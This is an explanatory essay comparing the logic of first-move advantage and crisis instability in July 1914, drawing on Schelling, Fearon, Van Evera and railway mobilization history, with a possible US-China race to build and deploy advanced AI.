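# AI Races, First-Move Advantage and the Crisis of July 1914

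## July 1914 and what crisis instability means

The First World War began in the summer of 1914, when a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew five of Europe's great powers into war in little more than a week. Historians still argue about the causes, but some of them, and many political scientists, hold that the way armies prepared to fight was partly to blame. Each government believed it would be worse off if the others mobilized first, calling up their reserves and moving their armies by rail to their starting positions for war. So each had a reason to hurry when delay might have saved the peace. Nuclear strategists worried about a similar pressure during the Cold War. In recent years, writers on artificial intelligence have begun to ask whether a contest between the United States and China to build and use advanced AI could put two nuclear-armed states in the same position.

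### From Sarajevo to Britain's entry

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot and killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. Men in Serbian military intelligence had helped arm Princip's group, and the government in Vienna decided to settle its conflict with Serbia by force. It first consulted its ally Germany. On 5 and 6 July Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised their support whatever Austria-Hungary chose to do. Historians call this the "blank check".

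That mattered because of the alliances. Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allied since 1879, and in 1882 they formed the Triple Alliance with Italy. France and Russia had formed an alliance in the 1890s, chiefly against Germany. Britain had settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, but had not promised to fight for either. It had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in an 1839 treaty. Serbia had no formal alliance with Russia, though Russia's leaders saw themselves as its protectors.

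For almost four weeks little happened in public. One reason was that Vienna wanted the French president to finish a state visit to St Petersburg first, so that French and Russian leaders could not agree on a reply face to face. On 23 July Vienna gave Serbia an ultimatum with 48 hours to answer. One demand was that Austro-Hungarian officials take part in the murder inquiry on Serbian soil.

| Date | What the powers did |
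|---|---|
| 25 July | Serbia mobilizes, then accepts most of the ultimatum but not all of it. Austria-Hungary breaks off relations and orders part of its army to mobilize against Serbia. |
| 26 July | Russia begins secret preparations short of mobilization. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Tsar Nicholas II approves general mobilization, then cuts the order back to the forces meant for Austria-Hungary. |
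| 30 July | The tsar changes his mind again and orders general mobilization, to begin the next day. |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization. Germany proclaims a "state of imminent danger of war" and gives Russia twelve hours to stop. |
| 1 August | France and Germany order general mobilization within the same hour. Germany declares war on Russia. |
| 2 August | German troops occupy Luxembourg. Germany demands free passage through Belgium. |
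| 3 August | Belgium refuses. Germany declares war on France. |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium. Britain demands that they withdraw and, when Germany does not comply, enters the war at 11 p.m. London time. |

Italy stayed neutral, on the ground that its treaty covered only a defensive war.

Twenty-five days passed between the murders and the ultimatum, but only five between Russia's order for general mobilization and Britain's entry into the war. Nobody in Vienna acted in early July as though a day's delay would lose a war. If fear of moving second helped cause the war, it did so in the last week, especially between 29 July and 1 August, when the tsar changed his mobilization order twice and Germany responded.

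### Crisis instability, preemption and prevention

Crisis instability is a condition in which a crisis itself gives states reason to attack, because each fears being worse off if the other attacks first. The original dispute may not be worth a war to anyone. In such a crisis, states attack because of the first-move advantage, which is what a state gains by acting before its rival instead of after it. The advantage does not have to be real, because a general who wrongly thinks that the first army to move will win has the same reason to hurry as one who is right.

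Two kinds of attack are easy to confuse here, and newspapers and politicians often use one word for both.

A preemptive attack is one that a state launches because it thinks its enemy is about to attack. On 5 June 1967, after Egypt had moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, Israel's air force destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Historians still dispute whether Egypt was about to strike. The Israeli government argued publicly that it was too dangerous to wait and see.

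A state launches a preventive attack because it expects its rival to be stronger later, even though the rival is not about to attack. In June 1981, Israeli jets bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapon at the time, but Israel feared it would have one within some years.

The difference matters for anyone trying to keep the peace. A government that fears an attack tomorrow may calm down if it sees the other side's troops go back to barracks. One that fears its rival's strength in ten years gets little comfort from that. The two fears can also sit together in the same decision, and in 1914 they probably did. An article in Military Strategy Magazine reports the view that fear of falling behind in the armaments race drove both Germany's blank check and its "preemptive" attack on France in August. By the definitions above, an attack that springs from such a fear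 is preventive, whatever the timetable of the final days made it look like. (The article itself traces the arms race to the powers' habit of using threats to intimidate one another.)

### What "moving first" means with AI

Most of the argument about AI and war concerns systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival.

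Whether AI could give any state such a lead is disputed. Rendall and colleagues report worries that it might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defense, and so cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them, and that others expect espionage to erase any lead before the state holding it can use it. But Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis." Because the danger depends on what states believe, it can arise before engineers settle whether such a lead is possible.

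The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that in late 2026 the United States is ahead of China in advanced chips and in the strongest models, but that China does not lag in generating electricity or in how fast it can build data centers. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is determined to reach superintelligence first. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) treat the race as a story that justifies spending and restrictions, and say people then cite the spending and restrictions as proof of the race. The American and Chinese governments have meanwhile begun to talk to each other about AI.

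"Moving first" in this contest can mean three different things, and a good deal of loose argument comes from sliding between them.

A country may develop a system first, meaning that one of its laboratories trains a model that no foreign laboratory can match. A recent example is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Ferguson cites Anthropic's own estimate that others would match it within six to 18 months, and concludes that the United States had something China did not for at least six months.

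A country may be the first to deploy an AI system, meaning to use it in the economy, research, cyber operations or the armed forces. Deployment can come long after development, or hardly happen at all. Anthropic announced Mythos without putting it on general sale. It gave access to more than 50 large organizations, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could look for weaknesses in software before attackers did.

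Or a country may attack first, with or without AI. The target might be the rival's armed forces, its networks, or the data centers where it trains its models.

In 1914, deploying an army was close to attacking with it. Mobilization placed huge armies at the frontier ready to fight, and under the German plan the rail movement continued directly into Luxembourg and Belgium. A neighbor that waited to see what the troops would do next might find out too late to respond. Deploying an AI system need not bring a country closer to attacking. For example, a bank that uses a model to check its own code puts no forces in position to attack, and its government can leave the system running for years without attacking anyone.

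Some deployments come closer to mobilization. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can also find them in a foreign power grid, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it is doing. Military use is a clearer example. During the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the Pentagon said it had struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, and press reports gave much of the credit to Maven, a Palantir targeting and data system that worked with Anthropic's Claude. Ferguson thinks these reports almost certainly exaggerate what AI did. He thinks it equally likely that they frighten America's adversaries. That fear may matter more for crisis instability than what AI actually did.

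AI is also harder for rivals to observe than mobilization was in 1914. Governments then could watch for call-up notices and troop trains, even if they misread them. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted as planes and missiles can, and measurements of what a model can do are often wrong. A state might therefore overlook a threatening deployment or take alarm at a harmless one.

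### Who has compared AI with the years before 1914

The best-known comparison came from Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, in an interview that *The Economist* published in May 2023. He likened relations between the United States and China to the classic situation before the First World War, because he thought that neither side had much room for political concessions and that any disturbance of the balance could end in catastrophe. He also thought that the rapid progress of AI left the two countries five to ten years to find a way of living together. His comparison was about diplomacy, and he did not claim that AI systems resembled mobilization plans. When he and the political scientist Graham Allison called for AI arms control in *Foreign Affairs* later that year, they drew mainly on the history of nuclear weapons.

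Allison himself draws an older parallel, to the Peloponnesian War, which the Greek historian Thucydides blamed on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. Rendall and colleagues quote Allison's description of AI as at the forefront of the "fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen". The cases in Allison's book on such rivalries, *Destined for War*, include Britain and Germany before 1914. His claim is about rising and declining powers, and it would hold or fail in much the same way if AI did not exist.

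Ferguson made the naval comparison in a October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay with Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Their example is HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship that Britain launched in 1906. Infobae's summary of the essay, *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), says the ship immediately made Britain's existing battle fleet obsolete and allowed rivals such as Germany to compete. The Russian translation, *Гегемония в кредит* (2026), or "Hegemony on Credit", adds that the resulting arms race forced Britain to double its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as a Liberal government was taking on new costs such as old-age pensions. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt infer that the contest between Washington and Beijing may depend more on who can pay for it than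 on who builds powerful AI first.

This is almost the reverse of a first-move advantage, because Britain lost much of its own lead by moving first. The passage is about money and the decline of empires, and it gives no reason for either side to attack in a crisis. Ferguson came closer to that question much earlier, in *The Pity of War*, his history of the First World War. In a passage reprinted in The Concord Review's *World War One* (2024), he writes that Germany's leaders gambled on war because they believed they were losing the arms race.

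Others have compared the present with 1914 on grounds that have little to do with technology. Interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is 2026 the New 1914?*, the Yale historian Odd Arne Westad rejected the popular Cold War analogy and compared the present to the early twentieth century instead, citing a retreat from globalization, the rise of new powers, nationalism and international terrorism. However, Kate Epstein objects in *Are Sino-US relations really comparable to the WWI-era Anglo-German rivalry?* that the usual analogy between China and imperial Germany rests on an outdated account of the past.

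Ferguson's June 2026 paper makes the argument closest to the logic of the July crisis, though he does not mention 1914 in making it. He compares the American lead in AI to the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. He suggests that China's president, Xi Jinping, may be thinking of "getting its retaliation in first", most likely by taking control of the waters around Taiwan and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Ferguson calls this preemption, which it would be if Xi expected an American cyberattack within days. But he also reasons that China's risk grows the longer it waits, which is a preventive motive. His evidence for either motive is thin. He infers what a rational and suspicious leader would fear, and supports the inference with an article in which China's minister of state security calls for special protection of "national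 strategic assets". The article shows that Beijing is worried about its security, but not that anyone there believes the side that moves first would win.

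## How an advantage from moving first can cause a war

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether the fear of being attacked first could lead two calculating governments into a war neither wanted. Suppose each side is tempted to strike first, but too weakly for that alone to cause a war. Each may then fear that the other will attack out of fear, which could strengthen the temptation on both sides until one of them attacks.

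### Two states that both prefer peace

The paper, which Schelling later reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so.

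Governments can reason the same way. State A does not want to attack state B, but it suspects that B is afraid of it and might strike first to protect itself. That gives A a reason to strike before B does. B can follow this reasoning, so it has more cause to be afraid than it had at the start.

A numerical example shows when such a fear is enough to cause war. Each state can attack or wait. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state making the choice, with peace set at zero.

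| | The other state waits | The other state attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **This state waits** | P = 0 (peace) | S = −8 (being attacked first) |
| **This state attacks** | F = −2 (attacking first) | W = −5 (both attack) |

Peace is the best outcome for both. A state that is sure its rival will wait should therefore wait too. A state that is sure its rival will attack should also attack, since −5 is better than −8. Between those extremes the choice depends on q, the chance that the rival attacks. Waiting is worth (1 − q)P + qS on average, and attacking is worth (1 − q)F + qW. Attacking is the better choice when

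q > (P − F) / ((P − F) + (W − S))

P − F is what a side loses by attacking a rival that would have kept the peace, here 2. W − S is what it loses by waiting when the rival does attack, here 3. The threshold is therefore 2/5, or 0.40. Schelling states the same rule in terms of odds, comparing the loss from wrongly attacking with the loss from wrongly failing to attack.

Suppose a surprise attack would do more damage than before, perhaps by destroying the victim's missiles before it could use them, so that S falls to −14. P − F is still 2 but W − S is now 9, and the threshold drops to 2/11, or about 0.18. Neither government has become greedier or gains more by attacking first, but one that puts the chance of attack at one in four would have waited before and now attacks. A first strike that does the attacker less harm has a similar effect. With S back at −8 and F raised from −2 to −1, the threshold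 is 0.25. The same arithmetic applies when the first move is a mobilization or, if the stakes were comparable, the deployment of an AI system.

### When fear multiplies and when it does not

Schelling found that a small fear does not grow until it passes the threshold when both players are calculating. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking even when it would do better to wait, whether through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war, and he assumed that both sides knew both chances. In his example, peace is worth 1, attacking a rival that waits is worth 0.5, a war in which both attack is worth 0, and being attacked while waiting is worth −0.5. These payoffs put the threshold at 0.5.

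If each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking in this way, waiting is worth 0.64 to each and attacking only 0.40. Both can see that neither has reason to strike in self-defense, so fear of an attack does not raise the risk of war above its initial level.

If B's chance rises to 0.8 while A's stays at 0.2, A does better by attacking. B would still prefer that both waited, which is worth 0.46 to it, compared with 0.40 for attacking while A waits. But B knows that A will attack, so it attacks as well. The long chain of "he thinks that I think" plays no part in this result, because either one side has reason enough to attack at the first step or neither side ever does. In Schelling's model the likelihood of attack stays at its original level or "becomes certainty."

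In the model, a state's ability to surprise its rival can hurt the state itself. In some cases A attacks partly because it hopes to catch B unprepared, and B attacks too because it expects this. Both would be better off if A visibly gave up the means of surprise. Schelling compares the two states to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. He says that if one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

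Each side's fear increases the other's when fear makes a side more likely to attack without any decision to do so. A nervous burglar is more likely to pull the trigger, which makes the householder more nervous. Schelling thought a government that decides by vote might behave similarly, because its members would have different thresholds for attacking and chance would affect who turned up to vote.

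His most practical example is a warning system. Radar operators may miss a bomber because they think it is a seagull, or make the opposite mistake. A state that thinks an attack is more likely will tell its operators to react on less evidence, so it will miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false alarms. This increases the risk that it will attack its rival by mistake, which gives the rival reason to make the same change. Each change is sensible on its own, but together they make both states less safe.

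In the earlier example with the threshold at about 0.18, suppose A puts the chance that B wants war at 0.15, so A waits. B then sets its warning system to react faster, which creates a 5 percent chance that a false alarm causes B to attack. The total chance of attack is now 1 − (0.85 × 0.95), or about 0.19, and A does better to strike, even though B's leaders are no more likely to want war than before. If the threshold were still 0.40, A would still wait.

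Both states would gain from an agreement to react more slowly. But as Schelling saw, neither could check whether the other was complying, because the agreement concerns how long officers would wait to be sure in a future emergency. He suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system.

### Fearon's bargaining condition

In the first example above, each state wants to attack only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt: everyone does best by cooperating, but only if they trust the others to do the same. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon finds it farfetched that two governments would fail to settle such a problem by talking if coordination were their only difficulty.

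His own account starts from harsher preferences. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Both would therefore prefer an agreement to leave each other alone over a duel. But neither can trust the other to keep it, because there is no sheriff to enforce it and a man who has been shot in the back can't retaliate.

Fearon applies this to two states dividing something worth 1, such as a territory. Let p_f be A's chance of winning a war if A attacks first, and p_s its chance if B does. The war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B. If A's share of the territory under a peaceful deal is x, A keeps the deal only when x is more than it expects from a surprise attack, which is p_f − c_A. B keeps it only when x is less than p_s + c_B. A share that satisfies both exists only if

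p_f − p_s < c_A + c_B

In words, the gain in winning chances from striking first must be smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war. The table shows one case that meets this condition and one that does not, both for evenly matched states that would each lose 0.15 in a war.

| | Smaller first-strike advantage | Larger first-strike advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning if A attacks first | 0.60 | 0.70 |
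| A's chance of winning if B attacks first | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Gain from striking first | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Combined costs of war | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A must get more than | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B will let A have less than | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Deals that both sides would keep | Any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 | None |

In the second case, an even split would still be better for both sides than a war in which they attacked at the same time, because the split would give each side 0.50 and the war would give each 0.35. But a side that cheated on the split by attacking first could expect 0.55.

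The expected losses from war matter as much as the advantage from striking first. If each side expects to lose more than half the value of what they are disputing, their combined losses exceed 1, the full value of the stake. Some deal is then always possible, because the first-strike advantage is the difference between two probabilities of winning and cannot be greater than 1. In a nuclear war over a limited stake, the combined losses would normally be far above that level. But if a government came to believe that its first strike would prevent retaliation, it would expect small losses itself, and a deal might no longer be guaranteed.

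Fearon doubts that many wars have begun in the extreme way shown in the last column. Even in July 1914, when Europe's leaders seem to have held strong views about striking first, he does not find that they thought one side would want to attack under any settlement. Military worries about moving second came late in the crisis and competed with political reasons to let the other side go first. Bethmann Hollweg, for example, wanted Russia to look like the aggressor so that Britain might stay out.

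Fearon thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other causes of war worse. Without such an advantage, the range of possible deals between the states in the table would be 0.30 wide. The smaller advantage cuts it to 0.10, so a misjudgment or a threat made to show resolve can more easily eliminate the remaining range. Powell (2006) groups this problem with shifts in power over time because in both cases a large, rapid change in relative strength can cause bargaining to fail.

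### Secrecy and haste

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, looked for Schelling's reciprocal fear in the historical record and found only one weak instance. Governments often expect others to attack them, but they rarely think fear would be the motive. Van Evera still considers first-move advantages dangerous, mainly because of their effect on diplomacy. A state that hopes to gain from surprise has to hide its strength and plans, and sometimes its grievances.

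China's entry into the Korean War is the best of his examples. American-led UN forces crossed into North Korea on 7 October 1950 and drove toward the Chinese border. China had been warning the United States to stay out, and the last of these warnings came on 13 October. By then Mao Zedong had decided to intervene, but he planned to hold a defensive line in the middle of North Korea and attack perhaps six months later. Then the UN commander, Douglas MacArthur, sent his army up the two coasts in separate columns, with a mountain range between them and their flanks exposed. This gave China an opening for a surprise attack.

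Mao changed his plan, and China nearly stopped issuing warnings. On 19 October he told other Chinese leaders that they would "only act, not talk." Chinese troops fought from 25 October to 7 November and then disappeared. They later released 27 wounded American prisoners to suggest that the Chinese army was short of supplies and retreating. American officials decided that the earlier warnings had been a bluff and that the Chinese force was weak. On 26 November China attacked and inflicted what Van Evera calls the worst ground defeat in American military history.

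A clear ultimatum might have stopped MacArthur, but it might also have led him to secure his army or strike first, and China would then have lost its chance to surprise him. The timing supports Van Evera's reading, because China changed its conduct as that chance appeared, while the Americans, who saw no such chance for themselves, did not change theirs. However, Mao had already decided to intervene by then, so the prospect of surprise better explains why China stopped trying to deter the Americans than why it was willing to fight them.

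Van Evera finds the same secrecy in 1914. Germany's mobilization plan included an immediate attack on Belgium, which German officers had kept secret in order to surprise the Belgians. When Russia's civilian leaders approved the first military preparations on 24 and 25 July, they therefore did not know that provoking Germany into mobilizing would lead to war at once.

A first-move advantage also leaves diplomats less time. By 29 July the Kaiser and the British government had both endorsed a proposal known as "Halt in Belgrade", under which Austria-Hungary would occupy the Serbian capital and then stop to negotiate. The Russian foreign minister backed something similar on 30 July, the day the tsar ordered general mobilization. Van Evera cites the historian Luigi Albertini, who thought the powers would probably have agreed on a plan of this kind if Russia had waited. Albertini was guessing about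 what Vienna would have accepted, and Vienna had wanted a war with Serbia since early July. Another harm from haste is easier to establish. Russian leaders doubted that Serbia was involved in the Sarajevo murders, and the dossier Austria-Hungary had prepared on Serbian involvement reached Russia only after the war had begun.

Van Evera lists seven major wars since 1740 that plausibly grew out of real or imagined first-move advantages, including the First World War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. But he argues that real first-move advantages are rare and that governments often exaggerate them. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), he explains that a surprise attack is more useful when conquest is easy and achieves little when defenders have the advantage. Suppose a surprise attack turns a two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one lead. An attacker that needs three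 to one to conquer its enemy still cannot do so, but one that needs only 1.5 to one now can.

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 shows that striking first can achieve less than the attacker hopes. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto hoped to "decide the fate of the war on the very first day." His planes surprised the American fleet, but Japan still lost the war.

### How often states attack preemptively

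If these pressures are strong, there should have been many preemptive wars. In 1995, according to an article from the Carnegie Council, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967.

Any such count depends on the researcher's judgment of what chiefly moved each attacker. For 1914 it is not even obvious who the attacker was. Austria-Hungary declared war first, and it did not think Serbia was about to invade. Russia was the first great power to order general mobilization against another. According to Van Evera, its leaders acted partly from fear that Germany would prepare in secret, partly to get ahead of Germany, and partly on false reports that Germany had already mobilized. Germany was the first to invade its neighbors, but its fear of Russia's future strength suggests a preventive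 war. Calling the whole war preemptive therefore puts great weight on decisions made over a few days at the end of July.

Reiter's other two cases are also open to argument. The Americans had no plan to attack China in November 1950, though Chinese leaders may have feared an attack, and Egypt's intentions in 1967 remain in dispute. So the true number may be lower than three, but it may also be higher. Van Evera counts Hitler's invasion of Norway in 1940 as preemptive, because Hitler feared the British would land there first.

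Preventive wars seem to be more common. According to the Carnegie Council article, most countries that attack without an immediate provocation believe they are acting preventively. Fearon also considers preventive motives more common, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If Taylor was right, the First World War does not belong on Reiter's list.

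Some scholars reply that preemptive wars are rare because governments see the danger and avoid it. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found only mixed support for the claim that offensive advantages cause war. He had reason to expect this, because losing a war may mean losing everything where conquest is easy, and leaders who care about survival should then take fewer risks. Van Evera accepts the logic but says that very few policymakers in history have argued that way.

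His own book contains something close to an example. In 1941 Stalin left the Soviet border fortifications unmanned so as not to provoke Germany. He was cautious for the reason Fearon's argument would suggest, and his caution made Hitler's invasion easier. During the Cold War, strategists urged the United States to protect its bombers from surprise attack and to do without weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, so that neither side would gain by going first. If that advice prevented a war, its success would not show up in a list of wars. Restraint can also have reasons other than caution. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the Pentagon's online archive, says that a strong American moral aversion to starting wars was probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its early nuclear monopoly.

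Reiter's count cannot show how dangerous it is for leaders to believe in an advantage from moving first, because it starts from wars that happened. One would also have to count the crises in which leaders held that belief and nobody attacked. Europe before 1914 would provide several examples. The great powers had confronted each other over Morocco and the Balkans with much the same armies, and had kept the peace among themselves each time.

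## Railway timetables and mobilization in July 1914

In the earlier crises over Morocco and the Balkans, no great power had ordered a general mobilization. Russia did so on 30 July 1914, and five days later German troops were fighting in Belgium. Some historians explain the war by the railway timetables, which they say left the politicians too little time to stop once the armies began to move.

### How an army mobilized

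In peacetime the continental powers kept only part of their armies in barracks. The rest were reservists, who had finished their military service and returned to civilian life. An army could multiply its strength in about two weeks by calling them up, as Van Evera notes in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984).

Each reservist already had an assignment, which in France depended on his age and where he lived. When the mobilization notices went up, he took a train to his depot, where he received a uniform and a rifle and joined a regiment. The regiment took another train to a concentration area near the frontier, where the army assembled before it marched. According to the Wikipedia article *1914 French mobilization*, the operation lasted 17 days, from 2 to 18 August, and involved more than three million men.

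General staffs drew up the train schedules for mobilization long in advance. A line could carry only so many trains a day, and each train had to unload its men, horses and guns and clear the track before the next one came in. The empty wagons then had to go back for another load. The French army took over the railways and left the public only a few trains on each line, according to *A Popular History of The Great War*. A staff officer who wanted to send one corps to a different frontier had to find new times for every train whose path the corps crossed.

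In 1870, Prussia used such a schedule to move nearly half a million men to their concentration areas in 11 days on nine railway lines, according to HistoryNet. It went on to defeat France, and the other continental powers copied the method.

Russia was the slowest to mobilize, needing a month or more, at least twice as long as Germany and Austria-Hungary. 1914-1918-Online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014) attributes this to its railways. Germany and Austria-Hungary had 32 lines running to the Russian border, 14 of them double-track. Russia had 13 lines on its side, only eight of them double-track.

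Germany could mobilize faster than Russia, which gave it a period when its army would be ready and Russia's would not. Suppose, in round figures, that Germany needed 15 days and Russia 30. If both started on the same day, Germany's whole army would be ready 15 days before Russia's. If Russia started five days before Germany, that advantage would shrink to ten days.

### The German plan and the attack on Liège

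General Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff until the end of 1905, built a war plan around that gap. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, altered it but kept the outline. Most of the army would go west, leaving a small force to guard the frontier with Russia. The strongest wing of the western army would pass through Belgium to avoid the French border fortresses. After defeating France in about six weeks, the army would return across Germany by rail to fight the Russians.

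Germany would follow this plan even if its quarrel was only with Russia. The planners assumed that France would attack as soon as the German army was busy in the east. They thought they could reach France quickly, while a campaign in Russia might drag on for years. Moltke's uncle, who had commanded the Prussian army in 1870, had later planned to defend in the west and make a limited attack in the east. Van Evera thinks Germany should have kept that older plan.

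Schlieffen had meant to send troops through the southern Netherlands as well as Belgium. Moltke wanted the Dutch to stay neutral so that Germany could trade through their ports if the war lasted. Avoiding Dutch territory left his northern armies a narrow passage between the Dutch border and the hills of the Ardennes, with the fortified Belgian city of Liège in the middle of it. The railway his armies needed ran through the city, over bridges and through tunnels that the Belgians could blow up.

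A ring of forts protected Liège, but in peacetime the ground between them was open. Belgium would fortify those gaps when it mobilized, and it would mobilize as soon as Germany did, so Moltke could not wait for his reservists. He planned to send six brigades at roughly their peacetime strength to take the city in the first days of the war. Before the war he wrote that this was possible only "if the attack is made at once."

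For this reason, German mobilization meant war in a way that Russian or French mobilization did not. A Russian or French army could finish assembling and wait on its own side of the border, but the German army had to enter Belgium before most of its men had reached the frontier. Neither Bethmann Hollweg nor Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy office, knew about the planned attack on Liège. Van Evera thinks even the Kaiser may not have been told. German troops entered Liège on 7 August and took the last fort on 16 August, later than the planners had hoped but soon enough for the main advance.

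### From the first Russian preparations to the German order

On 24 and 25 July, Russia's ministers and the tsar agreed on a set of preparatory measures, and the army telegraphed the orders on the evening of the 25th and overnight. Troops returned from summer camp to their garrisons, fortresses near the frontier prepared for war, and cadets became officers early. These steps would let Russia mobilize faster if it had to, but they did not call up most reservists. Russian officers remembered 1912, when Austria-Hungary had mobilized in the border province of Galicia without their noticing.

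The first reports of Russian preparations reached Berlin early on 26 July. By the afternoon of the 27th, German intelligence officers had concluded that the preparations were real.

On 28 July, after Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, announced that Russia would mobilize only against Austria-Hungary. He wanted to warn Vienna without threatening Berlin. Russia's generals then told him that they had no plan for a partial mobilization. It would leave out the Warsaw military district, which bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary. It would also disrupt the train schedules so badly that Russia could not mobilize against Germany afterwards. General Nikolai Yanushkevich, the chief of staff, told Sazonov that once the partial mobilization had begun, a general one "could not be put into operation."

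Some historians suspect the generals of exaggerating. Van Evera suggests that the generals might have done so because they were reluctant to prepare a partial mobilization that the civilians might use. They thought a partial mobilization dangerous because they expected Germany to join any war against Austria-Hungary.

On 29 July the tsar signed the order for general mobilization. That evening, as officers in St Petersburg were about to telegraph it to the districts, he received a message from Wilhelm II, his cousin by marriage, warning that Russian military measures would ruin the Kaiser's attempt to mediate. *Cousins on the Brink* (Žukas 2026) reports that Nicholas canceled the order within 20 minutes and allowed only the partial mobilization.

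In the early hours of 30 July, Nicholas wired back that Russia had decided on its current military measures five days earlier. He seems to have meant to reassure Wilhelm that these were only a defense against Austria-Hungary. Wilhelm, who thought he had been mediating in good faith, was furious. The same day Sazonov told the tsar that Germany had rebuffed every Russian effort to keep the peace and that Russia had to prepare for war. Nicholas gave way, and the order for general mobilization went out at about 6 p.m.

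Sazonov hoped to keep even the general mobilization secret. Van Evera cites Luigi Albertini, who thought Sazonov did not realize the army would put up posters announcing it. The next morning the German ambassador brought one of the red posters to the foreign ministry.

Berlin had reliable confirmation of Russia's general mobilization at 11:45 a.m. on 31 July and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m. That afternoon Nicholas wired Wilhelm that he could not halt the preparations for technical reasons, but promised that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks continued. Germany's ultimatum reached St Petersburg around midnight and gave Russia until noon on 1 August to stop. Russia did not answer. After the deadline, Nicholas wired that he understood why Germany had to mobilize and asked Wilhelm to confirm that this did not mean war. Wilhelm could not honestly confirm it,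 because under the German plan mobilization did mean war.

### The Kaiser's request to turn the army east

Kaiser Wilhelm signed the German mobilization order at about 5 p.m. on 1 August. Within minutes he learned of a telegram from his ambassador in London suggesting that Britain might stay out of the war, and keep France out too, if Germany did not attack France. He told Moltke to send the whole army east.

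Moltke refused. He said nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men, and an army sent east without preparation would arrive as a "disorganized mob" without supplies. Wilhelm stopped the division that was about to enter Luxembourg, although a few soldiers had already crossed the border. Later that evening it became clear that the ambassador had misunderstood the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. Wilhelm then told Moltke to do as he liked.

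This scene is weaker evidence that the timetable dictated Germany's decisions than historians often suggest. The general staff had kept a plan for an eastern deployment up to date until 1913, when Moltke dropped it. General Hermann von Staabs, who had headed the army's railway section, wrote a book after the war to show that he could have moved four of the seven German field armies east by the middle of August. Moltke may still have been right that a sudden change would have been chaotic, but Germany had no alternative schedule in 1914 because its general staff had decided not to keep one.

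Hamilton and Herwig's *War Planning 1914* (2010) warns against treating the war plans as fixed. Planning in most capitals was murky and continuous, and anxious officers sometimes reversed major decisions at the last minute.

### "War by timetable"

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor made the strongest claim, writing in his 1963 history of the war that it was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". He titled a later book on the subject *War by Timetable*. Barbara Tuchman, in *The Guns of August*, similarly described heads of state who tried to avoid war while military schedules forced them towards it.

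According to the railway timetable argument, the step each government took for its own safety made the next government's step unavoidable. On this account, Russia could not mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone, so a quarrel over Serbia brought Russian troops to the German border. Germany could not let Russia finish mobilizing, because the German war plan depended on acting before the Russian army was ready. Germany also could not mobilize without invading Belgium and attacking France.

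The argument holds only if leaders thought that a short delay would do serious harm. Van Evera collected their statements on this point, and many are extreme.

| Who | What he thought delay would bring |
|---|---|
| Joseph Joffre, French chief of staff | The loss of 15 to 20 kilometers of French territory for each day |
| Nikolai Yanushkevich, Russian chief of staff | Losing the war before Russia could draw its sword |
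| Alexander Krivoshein, Russian agriculture minister | "Certain catastrophe" |
| Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, German chancellor | East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia, open to the Russians |
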